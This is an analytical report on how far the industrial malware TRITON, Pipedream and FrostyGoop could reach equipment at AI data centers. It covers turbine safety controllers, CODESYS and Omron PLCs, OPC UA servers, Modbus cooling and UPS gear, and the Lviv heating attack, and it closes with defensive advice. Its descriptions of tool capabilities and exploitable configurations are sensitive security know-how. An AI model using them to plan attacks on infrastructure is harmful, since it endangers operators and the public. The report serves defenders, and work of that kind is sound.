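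On its turbomachinery pages, Schneider Electric markets Triconex for the most critical assets at oil and gas, petrochemical and chemical plants, while its design for AI data centers relies on building management and power monitoring software.

This is good circumstantial evidence that Triconex controllers are rare in data halls, but it isn't a count, because operators don't normally publish lists of their controllers. TrendAI's survey of equipment near data centers also doesn't list TriStation among its protocols, but that is weak evidence because owners have strong reasons to keep safety controllers off the public internet.

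Some battery rooms or fuel systems may well have a safety-rated controller from another manufacturer, but TRITON could not communicate with it. A claim that a particular data hall is exposed to TRITON would need evidence that the hall has a Triconex controller.

### Gas turbines on campus

Some AI campuses generate electricity on site from natural gas, often because a grid connection would take years. The share that do so in 2026 is hard to estimate because it depends on whether one includes planned projects, temporary generators, and adjacent power stations owned by other companies. Even an exact figure would only set an upper limit on TRITON's possible targets, because the gas may feed piston engines or fuel cells, which have different controls from turbines.

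If a turbine's generator suddenly loses its electrical load, the turbine can speed up until it breaks apart, so a protection system has to cut off the fuel almost at once. Other protections respond to a lost flame or heavy vibration. Some plants also use the hot exhaust to make steam, and those that burn extra fuel to do it need burner management, much as a refinery does.

Schneider Electric sells Triconex for turbines. Its *Turbomachinery control solutions* page offers controls for gas, steam and hydro turbines, and one of its brochures names Triconex as the platform for critical control. Framatome offers the same family of controllers to nuclear plants in *TRICON for Turbine Generator Control*. Industrial sites that generate their own power are also an established market for turbine controls. Schneider Electric's *Effective turbine controls for cogeneration facilities* is for factories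 that want steady electricity and lower grid bills, and an AI campus could build a power plant for the same reasons.

None of this shows that Triconex is the usual choice. The Schneider Electric brochure's figure of more than 5,000 customers covers the whole turbomachinery business, which also sells general-purpose Modicon controllers. Rivals have a large share of the market. Emerson's *Gas Turbine Control System* reports more than 1,100 installed systems in over 35 countries, on turbines from all the major manufacturers. Emerson's *Industrial & Peaking Turbine Controls* lists the company's own safety system as an option. Turbine manufacturers also supply their own controls.

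The age of the hardware narrows the overlap further. A campus that buys a new Triconex controller in 2026 should get the newer hardware, on which the 2017 malware doesn't run. But developers in a hurry may buy refurbished turbines or take over an existing power plant, and older controllers may come with them. The original code would work there only if the controller had the right processor and unpatched firmware, someone had left the key in program mode, and the attackers had a computer that could reach the safety network. There are probably few such sites, if any.

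An attacker who found one of these safety controllers at a power plant would still have no payload for it, because the plant's safety logic would differ from the refinery's. Some turbines also have protection that doesn't depend on the main controllers. Westinghouse's *Turbine Control and Protection* describes equipment for nuclear plants with hardwired overspeed protection that can trip a turbine within 5 milliseconds, even when the redundant controllers are offline. Changing the program in a safety controller would not remove a separate circuit like that.

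A power plant might be an easier target than the refinery in one respect. If prosecutors are right that the attackers wanted to cause damage, the two shutdowns in 2017 were failures for them. Someone who only wanted to interrupt an AI campus might be content with a turbine that trips safely. But the servers would lose power only if the batteries, the other generators and any grid connection failed to cover the loss, and an attacker couldn't learn from TRITON's code whether those backups were sufficient.

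### Protection as a target

TRITON's idea of attacking safety systems transfers much more easily than its code. Before 2017, many engineers could assume that a plant's safety system would still work after everything else had failed. CISA concluded that owners should consider the security of all safety systems, whoever made them. It also noted that copies of the malware are public and that attackers could build on them to target other equipment. In 2026 intruders disabled shutdown logic in ordinary PLCs, which suggests that attackers are still interested in protective functions.

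Even data centers without safety controllers depend on protective functions, such as those in generator controllers and protective relays. The refinery had separate controllers for running the process and protecting it, but in a generator or chiller, a single embedded controller often does both. An intruder who can reprogram that controller may be able to alter the protection along with the ordinary controls. Jeffries and colleagues recommend further layers of protection that a network intruder can't reprogram, such as relay-based logic and pressure relief valves. A data center operator could likewise check which shutoffs would still work if every networked controller on the site were compromised.

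The refinery also had time to catch the intruders. Idaho National Laboratory counted 41 observable signs of the attack before the August shutdown and judged that staff were more likely to notice 14 of them, including unauthorized remote logins and network traffic to the safety controllers outside working hours. Such signs are easier to pick out in hindsight, but the June shutdown was hard to miss, and the specialists who examined it were looking for a broken part. A data center operator whose generator trips for no clear reason may also be tempted to look for a broken part and restart the controller as soon as possible. A full reset would have erased TRITON from the controller's memory, along with much of the evidence.

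## How much data center equipment could Pipedream address?

Pipedream can communicate with much more equipment than TRITON can. It has dedicated functions for some smaller Schneider Electric and Omron controllers, and it uses protocols that hundreds of other manufacturers support. Some data center cooling machines may well contain a controller it could alter. But the published tests don't show that it could produce a planned physical effect in a data center, and most of Schneider Electric's data center products have little in common with its listed targets except the brand.

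### How the toolkit came to light

Analysts usually study industrial malware only after an attack, but Dragos and Mandiant, another security company, were both examining this toolkit by early 2022, and Mandiant was working with Schneider Electric. CISA and its partner agencies published their warning on April 13, 2022, and Dragos and Mandiant released their findings the same day. In a press statement, Schneider Electric described the toolkit as "still in development".

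Dragos' *PIPEDREAM*, a white paper released that day, states with high confidence that nobody had yet used the toolkit to disrupt or destroy anything. Schneider Electric wrote in a security bulletin, quoted in Security Management's *No Longer a PIPEDREAM*, that it knew of no confirmed or potential targets. Nozomi Networks' *INCONTROLLER* also reports no link to any incident. Neither Dragos nor Mandiant disclosed where it found the tools.

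Without a known victim, it is hard to tell what the developers wanted to attack. Dragos considered liquefied natural gas and electric power the likely targets, but didn't publish its evidence. Mandiant's *INCONTROLLER* (Kapellmann Zafra and Proska, 2022) says the developers might have written the existing modules for one or more specific sites. It also calls a state sponsor very likely and describes circumstantial signs of a Russian connection. The security company Forescout found no conclusive evidence of who was responsible (*Industroyer2 and INCONTROLLER*).

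### Five tools under two sets of names

Dragos named the toolkit Pipedream and Mandiant named it Incontroller. RH-ISAC's *New Cyber Tools Targeting ICS/SCADA Devices*, from a group that shares security information among retailers and hotels, concluded from matching technical details that the two companies and the US agencies were describing the same malware. The companies also gave the individual tools different names, which correspond as follows:

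| Dragos' name | Mandiant's name | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| EVILSCHOLAR | CODECALL | Find, alter and disable certain Schneider Electric PLCs, and send Modbus commands |
| BADOMEN | OMSHELL | Alter Omron PLCs and the motor drives connected to them |
| MOUSEHOLE | TAGRUN | Read and change values through OPC UA servers |
| DUSTTUNNEL | ICECORE | Control a compromised Windows computer and explore its network |
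| LAZYCARGO | No separate name | Gain deeper control of a Windows computer through a flawed driver |

The Schneider Electric tool imitates an engineer's workstation. According to CISA, it can search a network for Schneider PLCs, guess passwords, disconnect other users and crash a controller. The Omron tool can copy files to and from a controller and install a program there that accepts further commands. Dragos points out that such a program could stay in a PLC for years, because security software on Windows or Linux computers can't detect it.

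The two Windows tools help intruders move from an office network toward the controllers. They have no functions for industrial equipment, so whether they could run in a data center would depend on its Windows computers, not on the machinery those computers supervise. LAZYCARGO uses a driver from the motherboard maker ASRock, and CISA advises owners to watch for that driver on computers that don't normally have it.

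Dragos also found that an intruder could use a compromised Schneider Electric PLC as a relay into a protected part of the network. Many owners monitor only the traffic that enters and leaves their OT network, so they could miss one controller sending commands to another. Dragos therefore recommends monitoring traffic between controllers and looking for program changes outside maintenance periods.

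### Why a modular toolkit transfers more easily than TRITON

TRITON's developers wrote it for one type of safety controller and one range of firmware. Pipedream has separate tools that attackers can use alone or together, and its developers can extend them. *Understanding ICS Malware* (Wylie, 2025) explains that the attacks in EVILSCHOLAR, one of these tools, are plugins that share the base program's protocol code. Someone can therefore add an attack by writing a new plugin, without rewriting the communication code.

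Writing a new module can also take much of the work of building a new tool. If a site's controllers use a protocol that Pipedream lacks, developers have to implement the protocol, obtain a controller and test the result. So modularity mainly saves work when the new equipment resembles something the toolkit already supports. Kapellmann Zafra and Proska expected that attackers would almost always modify or customize the tools.

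Dragos compares Pipedream's design to Metasploit, a widely used program for testing network security, and believes Pipedream's developers expected less knowledgeable people to operate it. An operator who can find and crash a PLC from a menu needs less skill than the TRITON team had, but would still have to learn from another source what a given pump does in a particular building.

Another difference is that TRITON depended on a flaw in old firmware, while most of Pipedream misuses functions that engineers need for ordinary work, such as loading a new program onto a PLC, which an owner can't remove with a patch. In April 2022, Dragos' *CHERNOVITE's PIPEDREAM Malware Targeting Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* stated that Pipedream exploited no Schneider Electric or Omron vulnerabilities. But Dragos' later tests showed that the Omron tool relied on a login built into the controllers, which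 now counts as a vulnerability, and in June 2022 Dragos reported other vulnerabilities to Schneider Electric and the makers of CODESYS.

Dragos' early figures credit Pipedream with 38 percent of known ICS attack techniques in its article and 46 percent in its white paper. Both are percentages of the methods listed in the MITRE ATT&CK catalog, not estimates of the share of the world's controllers that the toolkit can affect.

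### CODESYS, the software inside many brands of controller

A PLC manufacturer can write all the controller's software itself or license much of it. CODESYS is the best-known licensed option. Its runtime sits inside the controller, runs the engineer's program and communicates with the engineering software. Manufacturers adapt the runtime to their own hardware, so PLCs from competing companies may exchange much the same messages with the computers that program them.

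Kapellmann Zafra and Proska quote a claim on the CODESYS website of several million compatible devices, of about 1,000 types, from more than 500 manufacturers. This marketing figure covers all industries and has no breakdown for data centers. Rapid7 (2023), a security company, notes that the software isn't always labeled, so a buyer may have CODESYS equipment without knowing it. An owner who doesn't know who made the PLC in a coolant distribution unit is unlikely to know which runtime it uses.

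Schneider Electric (2023) confirms that it embeds CODESYS in several Modicon controllers, including the M241, M251, M258 and M262. The first three are on CISA's list of Pipedream targets. The M262 isn't, although CISA warned that its list might be incomplete.

Analysts drew different conclusions from this in 2022. Dragos wrote that attackers might use the tools against controllers from hundreds of other vendors. CISA said more narrowly that the password-guessing function might work on other CODESYS devices, depending on their design. Kapellmann Zafra and Proska saw no evidence that the developers were interested in other specific devices. They thought the tool might work on other products with version 3 of CODESYS, but noted that some features, such as how it identifies a controller, might be specific to one manufacturer.

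CISA and Mandiant were more cautious about this. If two controllers share a runtime, the tool's protocol code will probably work on both, but manufacturers add their own hardware, settings and protections. One manufacturer may require a password to load a program, while another may let the customer decide. Even if the tool can change the program on both controllers, the programs will differ.

### What Dragos found when it ran the tools

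Dragos later bought some of the targeted equipment and tried the tools on it. *Analyzing PIPEDREAM*, Dragos' summary of an August 2022 talk by its analyst Jimmy Wylie, reports the results. They are the best public evidence of what Pipedream can do, although Dragos sells protection against it.

Part of the CODESYS code was broken. Its developers had made some wrong assumptions, so it could connect to the Modicon M241 and M251 without trouble only on networks of a certain size. After Dragos spent a couple of weeks correcting the code, it could connect to both Modicons, a Raspberry Pi computer and a Hitachi PLC.

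The Hitachi result is the strongest evidence that the tool can reach beyond Schneider Electric's products. But it came from Dragos' repaired version, and the published summary reports only a connection to the Hitachi PLC, not a change in the PLC's behavior. The result therefore demonstrates protocol transfer, and device transfer to a Hitachi controller is a reasonable inference. For most of the other 500 or so manufacturers, even the ability to connect is inferred.

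The evidence on Schneider Electric's own controllers is better. Dragos crashed an M251 and changed the program it was running. In both cases the engineering workstation lost contact with the controller until someone switched the power off and on again. Dragos' summary gives no results for the M221, M238, M258, LMC058 or LMC078, all of which its white paper lists as potentially affected.

Those lists include both strong and weak candidates. Kapellmann Zafra and Proska mark only the M251 as "targeted" and describe the M221 as "referenced", while the M258 has a weaker connection to the code than the M251. Computer Weekly's *Incontroller ICS malware has 'rare, dangerous' capabilities, says Mandiant* lists all three as known targets. A defender should check for every listed model, but a listing doesn't mean that anyone has demonstrated an attack on that model.

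Dragos crashed an Omron NX1P2 controller and had to reset it to factory settings before restoring its program. It also changed a running program to alter the speed of a motor. The tool worked on a second, smaller motor drive that wasn't on the original list, and the manufacturer's documents showed that the whole series shared the same functions. Dragos inferred that the tool probably affects every drive in the series, which seems sound.

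The tests also reduced one early fear. CISA and Dragos had both listed an Omron safety controller among the targets, and Mandiant had described a scenario in which attackers disable safety controllers to cause physical destruction. Dragos found that Pipedream could not change an Omron safety controller's program, because Omron uses a separate procedure for that. Dragos predicted that the developers would add this function next, but the 2022 tests can't show whether they did.

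Dragos produced physical effects only on processes it had built. It had written the motor's program that it altered, so it knew what to look for. An intruder who retrieves a program from a cooling machine would have to work out what each part controls, and would probably have no identical machine to practice on. Crashing the controller requires much less understanding, though other machines may still keep the servers cool.

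### OPC UA as an indirect route

OPC UA is a standard for exchanging data between industrial equipment and software from different makers. An OPC UA server typically collects values from several controllers and provides them to other programs, such as an operator's display. It gives the values a common structure, so the display doesn't need to support each controller's own protocol. Programs can also change values through the server if the owner allows it.

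MOUSEHOLE can find OPC UA servers, log in with default or stolen passwords, read how they organize their data and potentially write new values. Kapellmann Zafra and Proska suggest that attackers could use it to learn about a plant before choosing what to attack. OPC UA values often have names, which would help an intruder, as names in BACnet do.

CISA's original warning grouped OPC UA servers with devices over which the attackers could gain "full system access". The OPC Foundation objected. Its *CISA Alert (AA22-103A)* (2022) explains that the tool uses OPC UA as intended, with passwords obtained by other means, rather than breaking into the servers. The Foundation has an interest in defending its standard, but CISA's technical description supports it on this point. CISA also agrees that proper configuration greatly reduces the threat. A properly configured server accepts connections only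 from programs whose certificates are on its trusted list.

Dragos tested MOUSEHOLE in its laboratory on an OPC UA server connected to Rockwell Automation PLCs, which ran a model water pipeline. The tool worked, and Dragos then wrote an automated version that pushed the model outside its safe limits. None of the official target lists includes a Rockwell PLC, but the toolkit didn't need to support one because the server passed the new values to the PLCs.

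Many data centers use PLCs from Rockwell or Siemens, whose own protocols Pipedream doesn't support. MOUSEHOLE can still reach these PLCs indirectly if an OPC UA server allows outside programs to change their values. If the server only allows reading, as a power monitoring system might, the intruder can collect information but can't control the PLCs this way. Knowing who made a PLC is little help in determining which kind of access the server allows.

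It's hard to estimate how many data centers use OPC UA, because the servers should normally be on private networks that TrendAI's internet survey couldn't reach. Owners can tell much more reliably whether their own site uses it by checking the software that connects the site's PLCs to its BMS and power monitoring system.

### Comparing the targets with data center equipment

Pipedream mainly uses the industrial protocols CODESYS, OPC UA, Modbus, Omron's FINS and Schneider Electric's protocol for discovering controllers. These don't include BACnet or, apart from Modbus, the usual protocols of protective relays. The known tools therefore can't reach a building controller that uses only BACnet, unless another system, such as an OPC UA server, passes commands to it.

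The table below gives the highest level of transfer the evidence supports. It covers the equipment itself and assumes an intruder has already reached the right network.

| Equipment | Possible place in a data center | Transfer supported | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modicon M251 | Pumping or cooling machinery | Device | Strong: laboratory tests changed its program |
| Modicon M241 | Pumping or cooling machinery | Protocol; device likely | Good: tested connection and the same CODESYS base |
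| Modicon M221, M238 and M258; LMC058 and LMC078 | Small machinery; few obvious uses for the motion controllers | Device possible | Limited: on published lists, without published test results |
| Other CODESYS controllers | Any machine whose maker chose one | Protocol; device possible | Moderate: one Hitachi PLC, after repairs to the code |
| Omron NX and NJ PLCs | No common use documented | Device | Strong for the NX1P2, weaker for the others |
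| Omron safety controller | Unlikely in a data hall | None for its safety program | Good: the tested tool lacked the function |
| OPC UA servers | Between PLCs and supervisory software | Protocol; device if the server allows changes | Strong in a laboratory, but dependent on configuration |
| Other equipment with Modbus over Ethernet | CDUs, chillers, power meters | Protocol | Strong for basic messages, little evidence of useful effects |
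| Building controllers with BACnet only | Fans, valves and pumps under the BMS | None directly | Good: no known module uses BACnet |

No row in the table reaches process transfer. The evidence for device transfer comes from tests on the controllers, which don't show how many data centers have them. Schneider Electric sells the M241 and M251 to companies that build machines, so a cooling machine could easily contain one, but there is no public count of how many do.

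The evidence for Omron equipment in data centers is weaker still. Its listed controllers and drives mostly serve machines that need precise motion, such as packaging lines. Dragos mentions that such drives also operate valves in pipelines and breakers in electrical switchyards, so a campus with a large substation could conceivably have some, but this isn't evidence that any does. The official list also includes an Omron power supply, but it is a small unit that feeds 24-volt equipment in a control cabinet, not a UPS that backs up a hall of servers.

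### Where the overlap is only a brand name

Most Schneider Electric products closely associated with data centers are connected to Pipedream only by brand. Galaxy UPS systems, PowerLogic meters, SpaceLogic building controllers and Motivair cooling units don't appear on the published lists. The toolkit may be able to exchange Modbus messages with some of them, but it could do the same with a competitor's products. A Motivair unit could be an exception if its unnamed PLC is a listed model.

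Modicon is a less obvious case, because the listed controllers carry that name too. The lists don't include the larger M340 and M580, or the M171, M172 and M173, which are the company's lines for cooling machinery. Schneider Electric's April 2024 list of products affected by CODESYS vulnerabilities includes the M241, M251, M258 and M262 but none of these five. A vulnerability notice doesn't fully describe what is inside every controller, but this one fits the other evidence that these five differ from the listed controllers. The 2026 intrusions that involved the M340 used the makers' own software and are a separate matter.

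The name EcoStruxure could cause similar confusion because Schneider Electric uses it for many products. Pipedream imitates some of the communication of one of them, EcoStruxure Machine Expert, which engineers use to program the M241 and M251 controllers. A defender therefore needs to know the exact product and version.

Dragos argued in 2022 that focusing on the equipment vendor was "misplaced" because attackers could develop modules for other manufacturers. That is good advice for planning defenses, but what the known toolkit can do today depends heavily on the equipment's exact model, runtime and configuration.

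Dragos also suggests replacing network messages between critical skids and the central control system with hardwired signals where feasible. A skid is a machine that arrives assembled on a frame, as many cooling and pumping units do. The central system can start the skid or receive its alarms over a hardwired connection, but an intruder can't use that wire to load a new program. But operators get less data this way, and data center owners value that data for saving energy.

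### Patches and discoveries since 2022

In a security bulletin (version 1.1 is dated April 14, 2022), Schneider Electric told customers to update their software and firmware, replace default accounts and passwords, and restrict access to the controllers. The company has since disclosed more flaws in the same controller families. It warned in a 2023 notice on CODESYS that attackers might be able to stop some controllers or run their own code on them. In December 2024, it disclosed another vulnerability, which affected all versions of the M241 and M251 at the time.

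These notices mean that a controller still running 2022 firmware has more known weaknesses than it had when Pipedream became public, though they don't establish that the toolkit's developers used any of the later flaws. Data center owners may find updates awkward, because the maker of a chiller or pumping unit often has to approve new firmware for the controller inside it. Updates don't remove the ordinary programming functions, so owners still need strong passwords and a network that lets only a few workstations reach the controllers.

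Recovery deserves as much attention, because Dragos warned that some disabled controllers might have to go back to the manufacturer. It recommended keeping spare parts and copies of firmware, configurations and licenses. CISA advises owners to keep the backups offline and check that nobody has altered them. A data center with a spare controller but no copy of its program would still have to wait for the machine's maker to supply one.

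One of the Windows tools, LAZYCARGO, became public, and Forescout published a detailed analysis of it in 2022. The tool gives attackers little help with industrial equipment because it only affects Windows. A public release of the code that targets controllers would be more serious, because other groups could then repair and extend it as Dragos did.

A long period without a reported attack would be weak evidence that nobody had used Pipedream. Much of its traffic looks like the traffic from an engineer's normal work, few owners keep detailed records from their PLCs, and companies don't have to publish every failure they investigate. The developers could also have rewritten the tools after 2022, and defenders who looked only for the original files would miss the new version.

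## Does speaking Modbus make FrostyGoop a general tool?

FrostyGoop can exchange valid messages with almost any device that uses Modbus over Ethernet, including a lot of data center equipment. But it contains no information about what the numbers in those devices mean, so the attacker has to supply it. Many of the devices also wouldn't accept changes to those numbers.

### The attack on heating in Lviv

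Late on January 22, 2024, intruders began interfering with the controllers of a municipal heating company in Lviv. Temperatures were below freezing, and repairs took almost two days. Dragos analysts Graham, Ahlers and O'Meara (2024) give the fullest account in *Impact of FrostyGoop ICS Malware on Connected OT Systems*, relying on details from Ukraine's security service. They write that the attack disrupted heating for more than 600 apartment buildings.

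The company used ENCO controllers, which regulate district heating, hot water and ventilation. The intruders replaced the controllers' firmware with an older version that lacked the monitoring the company relied on, so operators could no longer observe the process. They also made the controllers report false measurements. Dragos reported in a 2025 infographic that false temperature readings kept the heating actuators from switching on. A controller calculates its output from its readings, so a false reading can cut the heat without a shutoff command. The intruders did not try to destroy the controllers.

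Sources disagree about the scale of the disruption. The Record's *FrostyGoop malware left 600 Ukrainian households without heat this winter* reports that the security service told a reporter that more than 600 households lost heating and hot water. That is far fewer people than 600 apartment buildings would hold. Dragos' infographic gives a figure of about 100,000 customers, which may come from local news reports that placed the disruption in a district of around 100,000 people. Trout, a security vendor, writes that another source, SCADASEC, cites Ukrainians who consider the event smaller than Dragos does.

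### How firmly Dragos links the program to the attack

Dragos discovered FrostyGoop in April 2024, three months after the attack in Lviv, while sorting through suspicious files. Its analysts first judged, with low confidence, that someone had written the program for testing. They changed their minds after the Ukrainians described the attack.

In their brief, Graham and colleagues write that Dragos "assesses" that the intruders used FrostyGoop in Lviv, but they give no level of confidence. Dragos' *How to Protect Against FrostyGoop* describes this as "likely". Dragos has moderate confidence in a different claim, that someone used FrostyGoop against ENCO controllers that were open to the internet. The evidence is a configuration file, found with the program, that contained the network address of one such controller.

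*FrostyGoop’s Zoom-In*, an analysis by Palo Alto Networks' security research team Unit 42, traced the address in that file to a device in Romania and found that the file contained only commands to read values, so it was not the one that cut off the heat. Someone had uploaded it to VirusTotal, a public service for scanning suspicious files, by October 10, 2023. It could be left over from a test or scouting. Neither company's analysis includes a file with the changes made in Lviv, so outsiders can't check how much FrostyGoop contributed.

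Accounts also differ on where the program ran. Graham and colleagues report that the intruders sent commands to the controllers directly from their own machines. In *What's the Scoop on FrostyGoop*, Conway and Parsons of the SANS Institute, a security training organization, point out that the intruders therefore didn't have to install malware inside the company, where investigators might have found it. But Dragos' 2025 infographic shows FrostyGoop installed on an ENCO workstation in the company's network, without explaining the change. If the earlier account is right, antivirus software on the company's computers could not have caught the program, and only someone monitoring the network might have.

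How the intruders got in is uncertain too. Graham and colleagues write that the intruders "possibly" entered in April 2023 through a flaw in an internet-facing router, but that investigators could not determine which flaw. The intruders collected passwords in November and December, and connected to internet addresses in Moscow on the day the attack began. Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 has not confirmed the router as the point of entry and suggests the attackers might have used exposed OT devices instead. MITRE's *FrostyGoop Incident* (2024) describes the entry as "likely exploitation" of an external service.

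In all of these accounts, the intruders needed a network path to the controllers. They had one because the company had not adequately separated its router, four management servers and heating controllers. Conway and Parsons note that the attack exploited no vulnerability in the controllers themselves.

### What the program does

FrostyGoop needs a device's network address and a list of tasks, which the attacker can put in a configuration file. Each task specifies a numbered value, whether to read or change it, and, for a change, the new value. A second file can set a start time and the delays between commands. The program connects to the device, works through the list, records the replies and exits.

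FrostyGoop's developers used a Modbus library that anyone can download. Mark Graham of Dragos called the malware "a simple tool" in CyberScoop's *Simple ‘FrostyGoop’ malware responsible for turning off Ukrainians’ heat in January attack*.

The program's simplicity also limits it. Modbus sorts values into four tables, and FrostyGoop uses only the one for writable 16-bit numbers. It can read these numbers, change one of them or change several in a row. If a pump starts and stops through a writable bit, which belongs to another table, FrostyGoop can't operate it unless the manufacturer also provides the command as a number. FrostyGoop also can't contact a device on a serial cable unless a gateway connects the cable to an Ethernet network. None of its three functions is meant for loading firmware, so the intruders in Lviv probably used another tool for the downgrade.

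FrostyGoop's log shows a plus sign when a device accepts a command and a minus sign when it returns an error. An attacker who sees a plus sign knows that the message was valid, but not whether it affected the equipment.

### One number in three devices

Graham and colleagues judge with moderate confidence that FrostyGoop "could affect many devices" because it uses Modbus generically. Unit 42 goes further, saying that FrostyGoop can attack any type of device that uses Modbus over Ethernet. That is close to correct if "attack" means sending a valid message.

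The same Modbus write can have different effects on different devices. Suppose an attacker's configuration file writes the number 180 to the same slot on three devices in a data center. The first is a cooling unit that keeps its temperature set point in that slot, in tenths of a degree, so 180 means 18.0 °C. The second is a motor drive that keeps the pump speed there, so 180 means 180 revolutions per minute. The third doesn't use the slot, and either returns an error or stores a number that its program never reads.

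The same valid message would make one room colder, probably slow one pump and do nothing to the third device. If the cooling unit's set point was already 18.0 °C, the message would have no effect there either. An attacker who wanted the servers to overheat would instead have cooled the room with the first device, and the log might show a plus sign for all three devices.

Modbus can't detect the mismatch. Its error code for illegal values covers badly formed messages, not unreasonable temperatures, according to PTC's *Modbus Exception Codes*.

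Some products share their numbering. *Exception codes*, a page from a motor drive manual, explains that communication profiles define the meaning of the data that Modbus carries. Drives with the same profile should interpret a command the same way, so a file that works on one may well work on the others. Transfer is therefore much more plausible within a product line than across all Modbus devices.

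An attacker can't look up what a programmable controller's Modbus values mean in the manufacturer's manual, because whoever programs the controller decides that. *ICSLure* (2025) describes a decoy wind farm built from a real Siemens PLC and a simulated turbine. The researchers wrote the PLC's program and chose which Modbus values would hold the wind speed, the rotor speed and the turbine's state, so an attacker could not identify them from Siemens' manuals. FrostyGoop can read blocks of values, which helps a little, but the values it reads have no names attached.

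### Meters, UPS cards, generators and cooling units

Many Modbus connections in data centers, including those to most power meters, are used only for monitoring. Some meters also let a user change settings, and a wrong setting could mislead staff about how much power a room draws.

Whether FrostyGoop could change values on a UPS depends on the product. *Modbus Register Map*, Schneider Electric's document for the Galaxy VS and some Galaxy PX models, lists only the Modbus function for reading numbers. *Easy UPS SRV/SRVL Modbus Register Map* states that those smaller units support no other function. If the products behave as documented, FrostyGoop could read their battery status but would get an error if it tried to change a value. Tripp Lite's *MODBUS Management Accessory Card for UPS* describes a card that supports both reading and writing, but the card uses a serial cable, so FrostyGoop would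 need a gateway to reach it.

A generator's controller may only report status and alarms, or it may also accept remote start and stop commands. Owners often have to enable remote control, and a selector switch on the panel may override it. Two identical generators can respond differently to the same message because their owners set them up differently.

Cooling equipment is more likely to accept changes, because saving energy depends on adjusting set points and speeds. The controller in a coolant distribution unit (CDU) often sends pump speeds to the drives over Modbus, and the drives have to accept them. But this traffic usually stays on a small network inside the machine. *ICSLure* explains that an attacker typically can't interact with such devices through the PLC, because the PLC shields them. Even if an attacker got onto that network and changed a drive's speed, the controller may send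 a new one a moment later.

Even a device that accepts changes may reject a particular number. GE's *Modbus Exception Codes*, for the company's CIMPLICITY supervisory software, describes errors for numbers outside the limits an engineer has configured and for changes to read-only values. Such limits stop absurd numbers but still allow a wrong number that would be reasonable on another day.

Owners also can't assume such limits work. O'Brien (2025), in *OT security*, reviewed 88 vulnerabilities in products from four well-known data center suppliers. Missing checks on incoming data were among the five most common weaknesses, and O'Brien warns that they can let an attacker change set points. An owner would have to test the equipment, or ask the manufacturer for its test results, to find out.

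A simple gateway between Ethernet and a serial cable forwards whatever it receives, which lets FrostyGoop reach devices it couldn't otherwise contact. But other gateways can be set to forward read requests and block write requests.

A data diode is stricter, because its hardware passes data in only one direction. O'Brien (2026), in *Real-time telemetry requires modern, flexible cybersecurity*, presents diodes as a way to send readings from the OT network to IT systems, and reports that one global data center operator is exploring them. Because a Modbus device sends readings only in response to a request, software on the OT side has to collect them and pass copies through the diode. An intruder on the IT side can't send a command back through it. The diode doesn't stop an intruder who is already in the OT network or who enters through a contractor's separate connection.

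### How often operators enable remote control

The best public figures on off-site control come from Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers and surveys their operators. *Cyber incidents are common — and often significant* (Donnellan, 2024) reports the share of operators who said they could control each of eight systems from off site, including cooling, generators, UPS systems, fire systems and door access. The share ranged from 7 to 31 percent, depending on the system and the year, and generally rose from 2023 (242 respondents) to 2024 (287 respondents).

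So no more than about a third of the operators surveyed could control any one system on the list from off site. This is some evidence against the idea that anyone who gets into a data center's remote connection can operate the machinery. It is much weaker evidence about FrostyGoop, which needs a device that accepts changes from somewhere on the network. A chiller that nobody can control from off site may still take its set point from a BMS over the building's network, and an intruder on that network might be able to change it. The share of data centers with some writable Modbus equipment is probably well above the survey's figures, but the survey didn't measure it. The survey also covered many kinds of data centers around the world, few of which would have been large AI campuses.

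Third-party access to internal networks may matter as much as formal remote control. Donnellan reports that 43 percent of operators let vendors or other third parties connect in 2024, mostly to fix problems or as a condition of service. The figure was 38 percent in Uptime Institute's *Cybersecurity incidents grow costlier amid persistent complexity* (2025), the same as in 2023, so there is no clear trend. Only subscribers can see the full results of Uptime Institute's *2026 Security Survey* (2026).

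AI campuses may eventually have more writable connections than older sites. O'Brien (2026) describes a March 2026 pilot in which AI software adjusted the temperature set points of CDUs that cooled Nvidia chips. The software reduced chip temperature spikes by 75 to 80 percent because it could respond within 10 seconds instead of several minutes. O'Brien thinks such software probably changes set points using OT protocols over an ordinary network. If the software fails, the CDU goes back to its own control program. O'Brien expects most operators to remain skeptical of AI control until suppliers resolve the security problems.

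### What "many devices" amounts to

FrostyGoop can communicate with nearly all equipment that supports Modbus over Ethernet, provided that the attacker has a network path to it. The number of such devices on the public internet is uncertain. Graham and colleagues counted more than 46,000 industrial devices in 2024, while Unit 42 counted 1,088,175 in about a month that fall. The two groups must have counted very different things, and neither figure shows how many devices accept changes.

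Whether FrostyGoop works on a device depends on the product and its settings. It should fail on a UPS that only allows reading, and could succeed on a cooling unit with writable set points if the attacker has the right list of values. Lviv is the only known case of FrostyGoop changing how a controller behaves in a real attack, assuming Dragos is right that the intruders used it there. The Lviv configuration would be of little use in a data center. Unit 42 found only 32 ENCO devices exposed to the internet, all in Romania or Ukraine, and no source reports ENCO controllers in data centers.

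There is no public evidence of process transfer to a data center. In Lviv, the heat went off because the intruders chose false readings that suited a heating system, and the firmware downgrade made the problem harder to see. A data center's cooling controllers also depend on temperature readings, so the same approach could work there. But servers measure their own temperatures too, so a false reading in one cooling controller should be easier to notice than one in a heating station, if the server and cooling teams share their data.

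Because so many Modbus connections exist only for monitoring, defenders can also watch for commands that change values. Dragos sells software that raises an alert the first time it sees such a command on a given device. On a network of power meters, these commands would be rare enough to investigate every time. Pump drives receive new speeds constantly, so an alert there would have to depend on which machine sent the command. Conway and Parsons also advise owners to practice switching equipment to manual control, which would let staff keep the cooling running while they find out which readings are false.

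## Do attackers need a special toolkit at all?

Attackers probably don't need a special toolkit if they can already reach the controllers. In 2026, attackers reprogrammed PLCs at US water utilities and other sites with the manufacturers' own engineering software. A separate series of attacks, some probably by the same people, spoiled food at hundreds of European supermarkets by changing ordinary settings in refrigeration controllers. The published accounts describe many controllers that were reachable from the internet, but nothing like TRITON or Pipedream.

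### From Unitronics to three larger manufacturers

The campaign against PLCs began in November 2023, when a group calling itself CyberAv3ngers started attacking controllers from Unitronics, an Israeli manufacturer. The FBI's *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), an advisory written with CISA and five other agencies, reports at least 75 compromised devices at water utilities and in other sectors. The agencies link the group to the cyber command of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC).

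IntelFusions' *CyberAv3ngers pre-positioned servers to hit water PLCs* (2026) describes a political message on the operators' screens as the group's calling card at the time. The attackers also replaced the controllers' working programs with their own, and the FBI reports that this code still turns up today.

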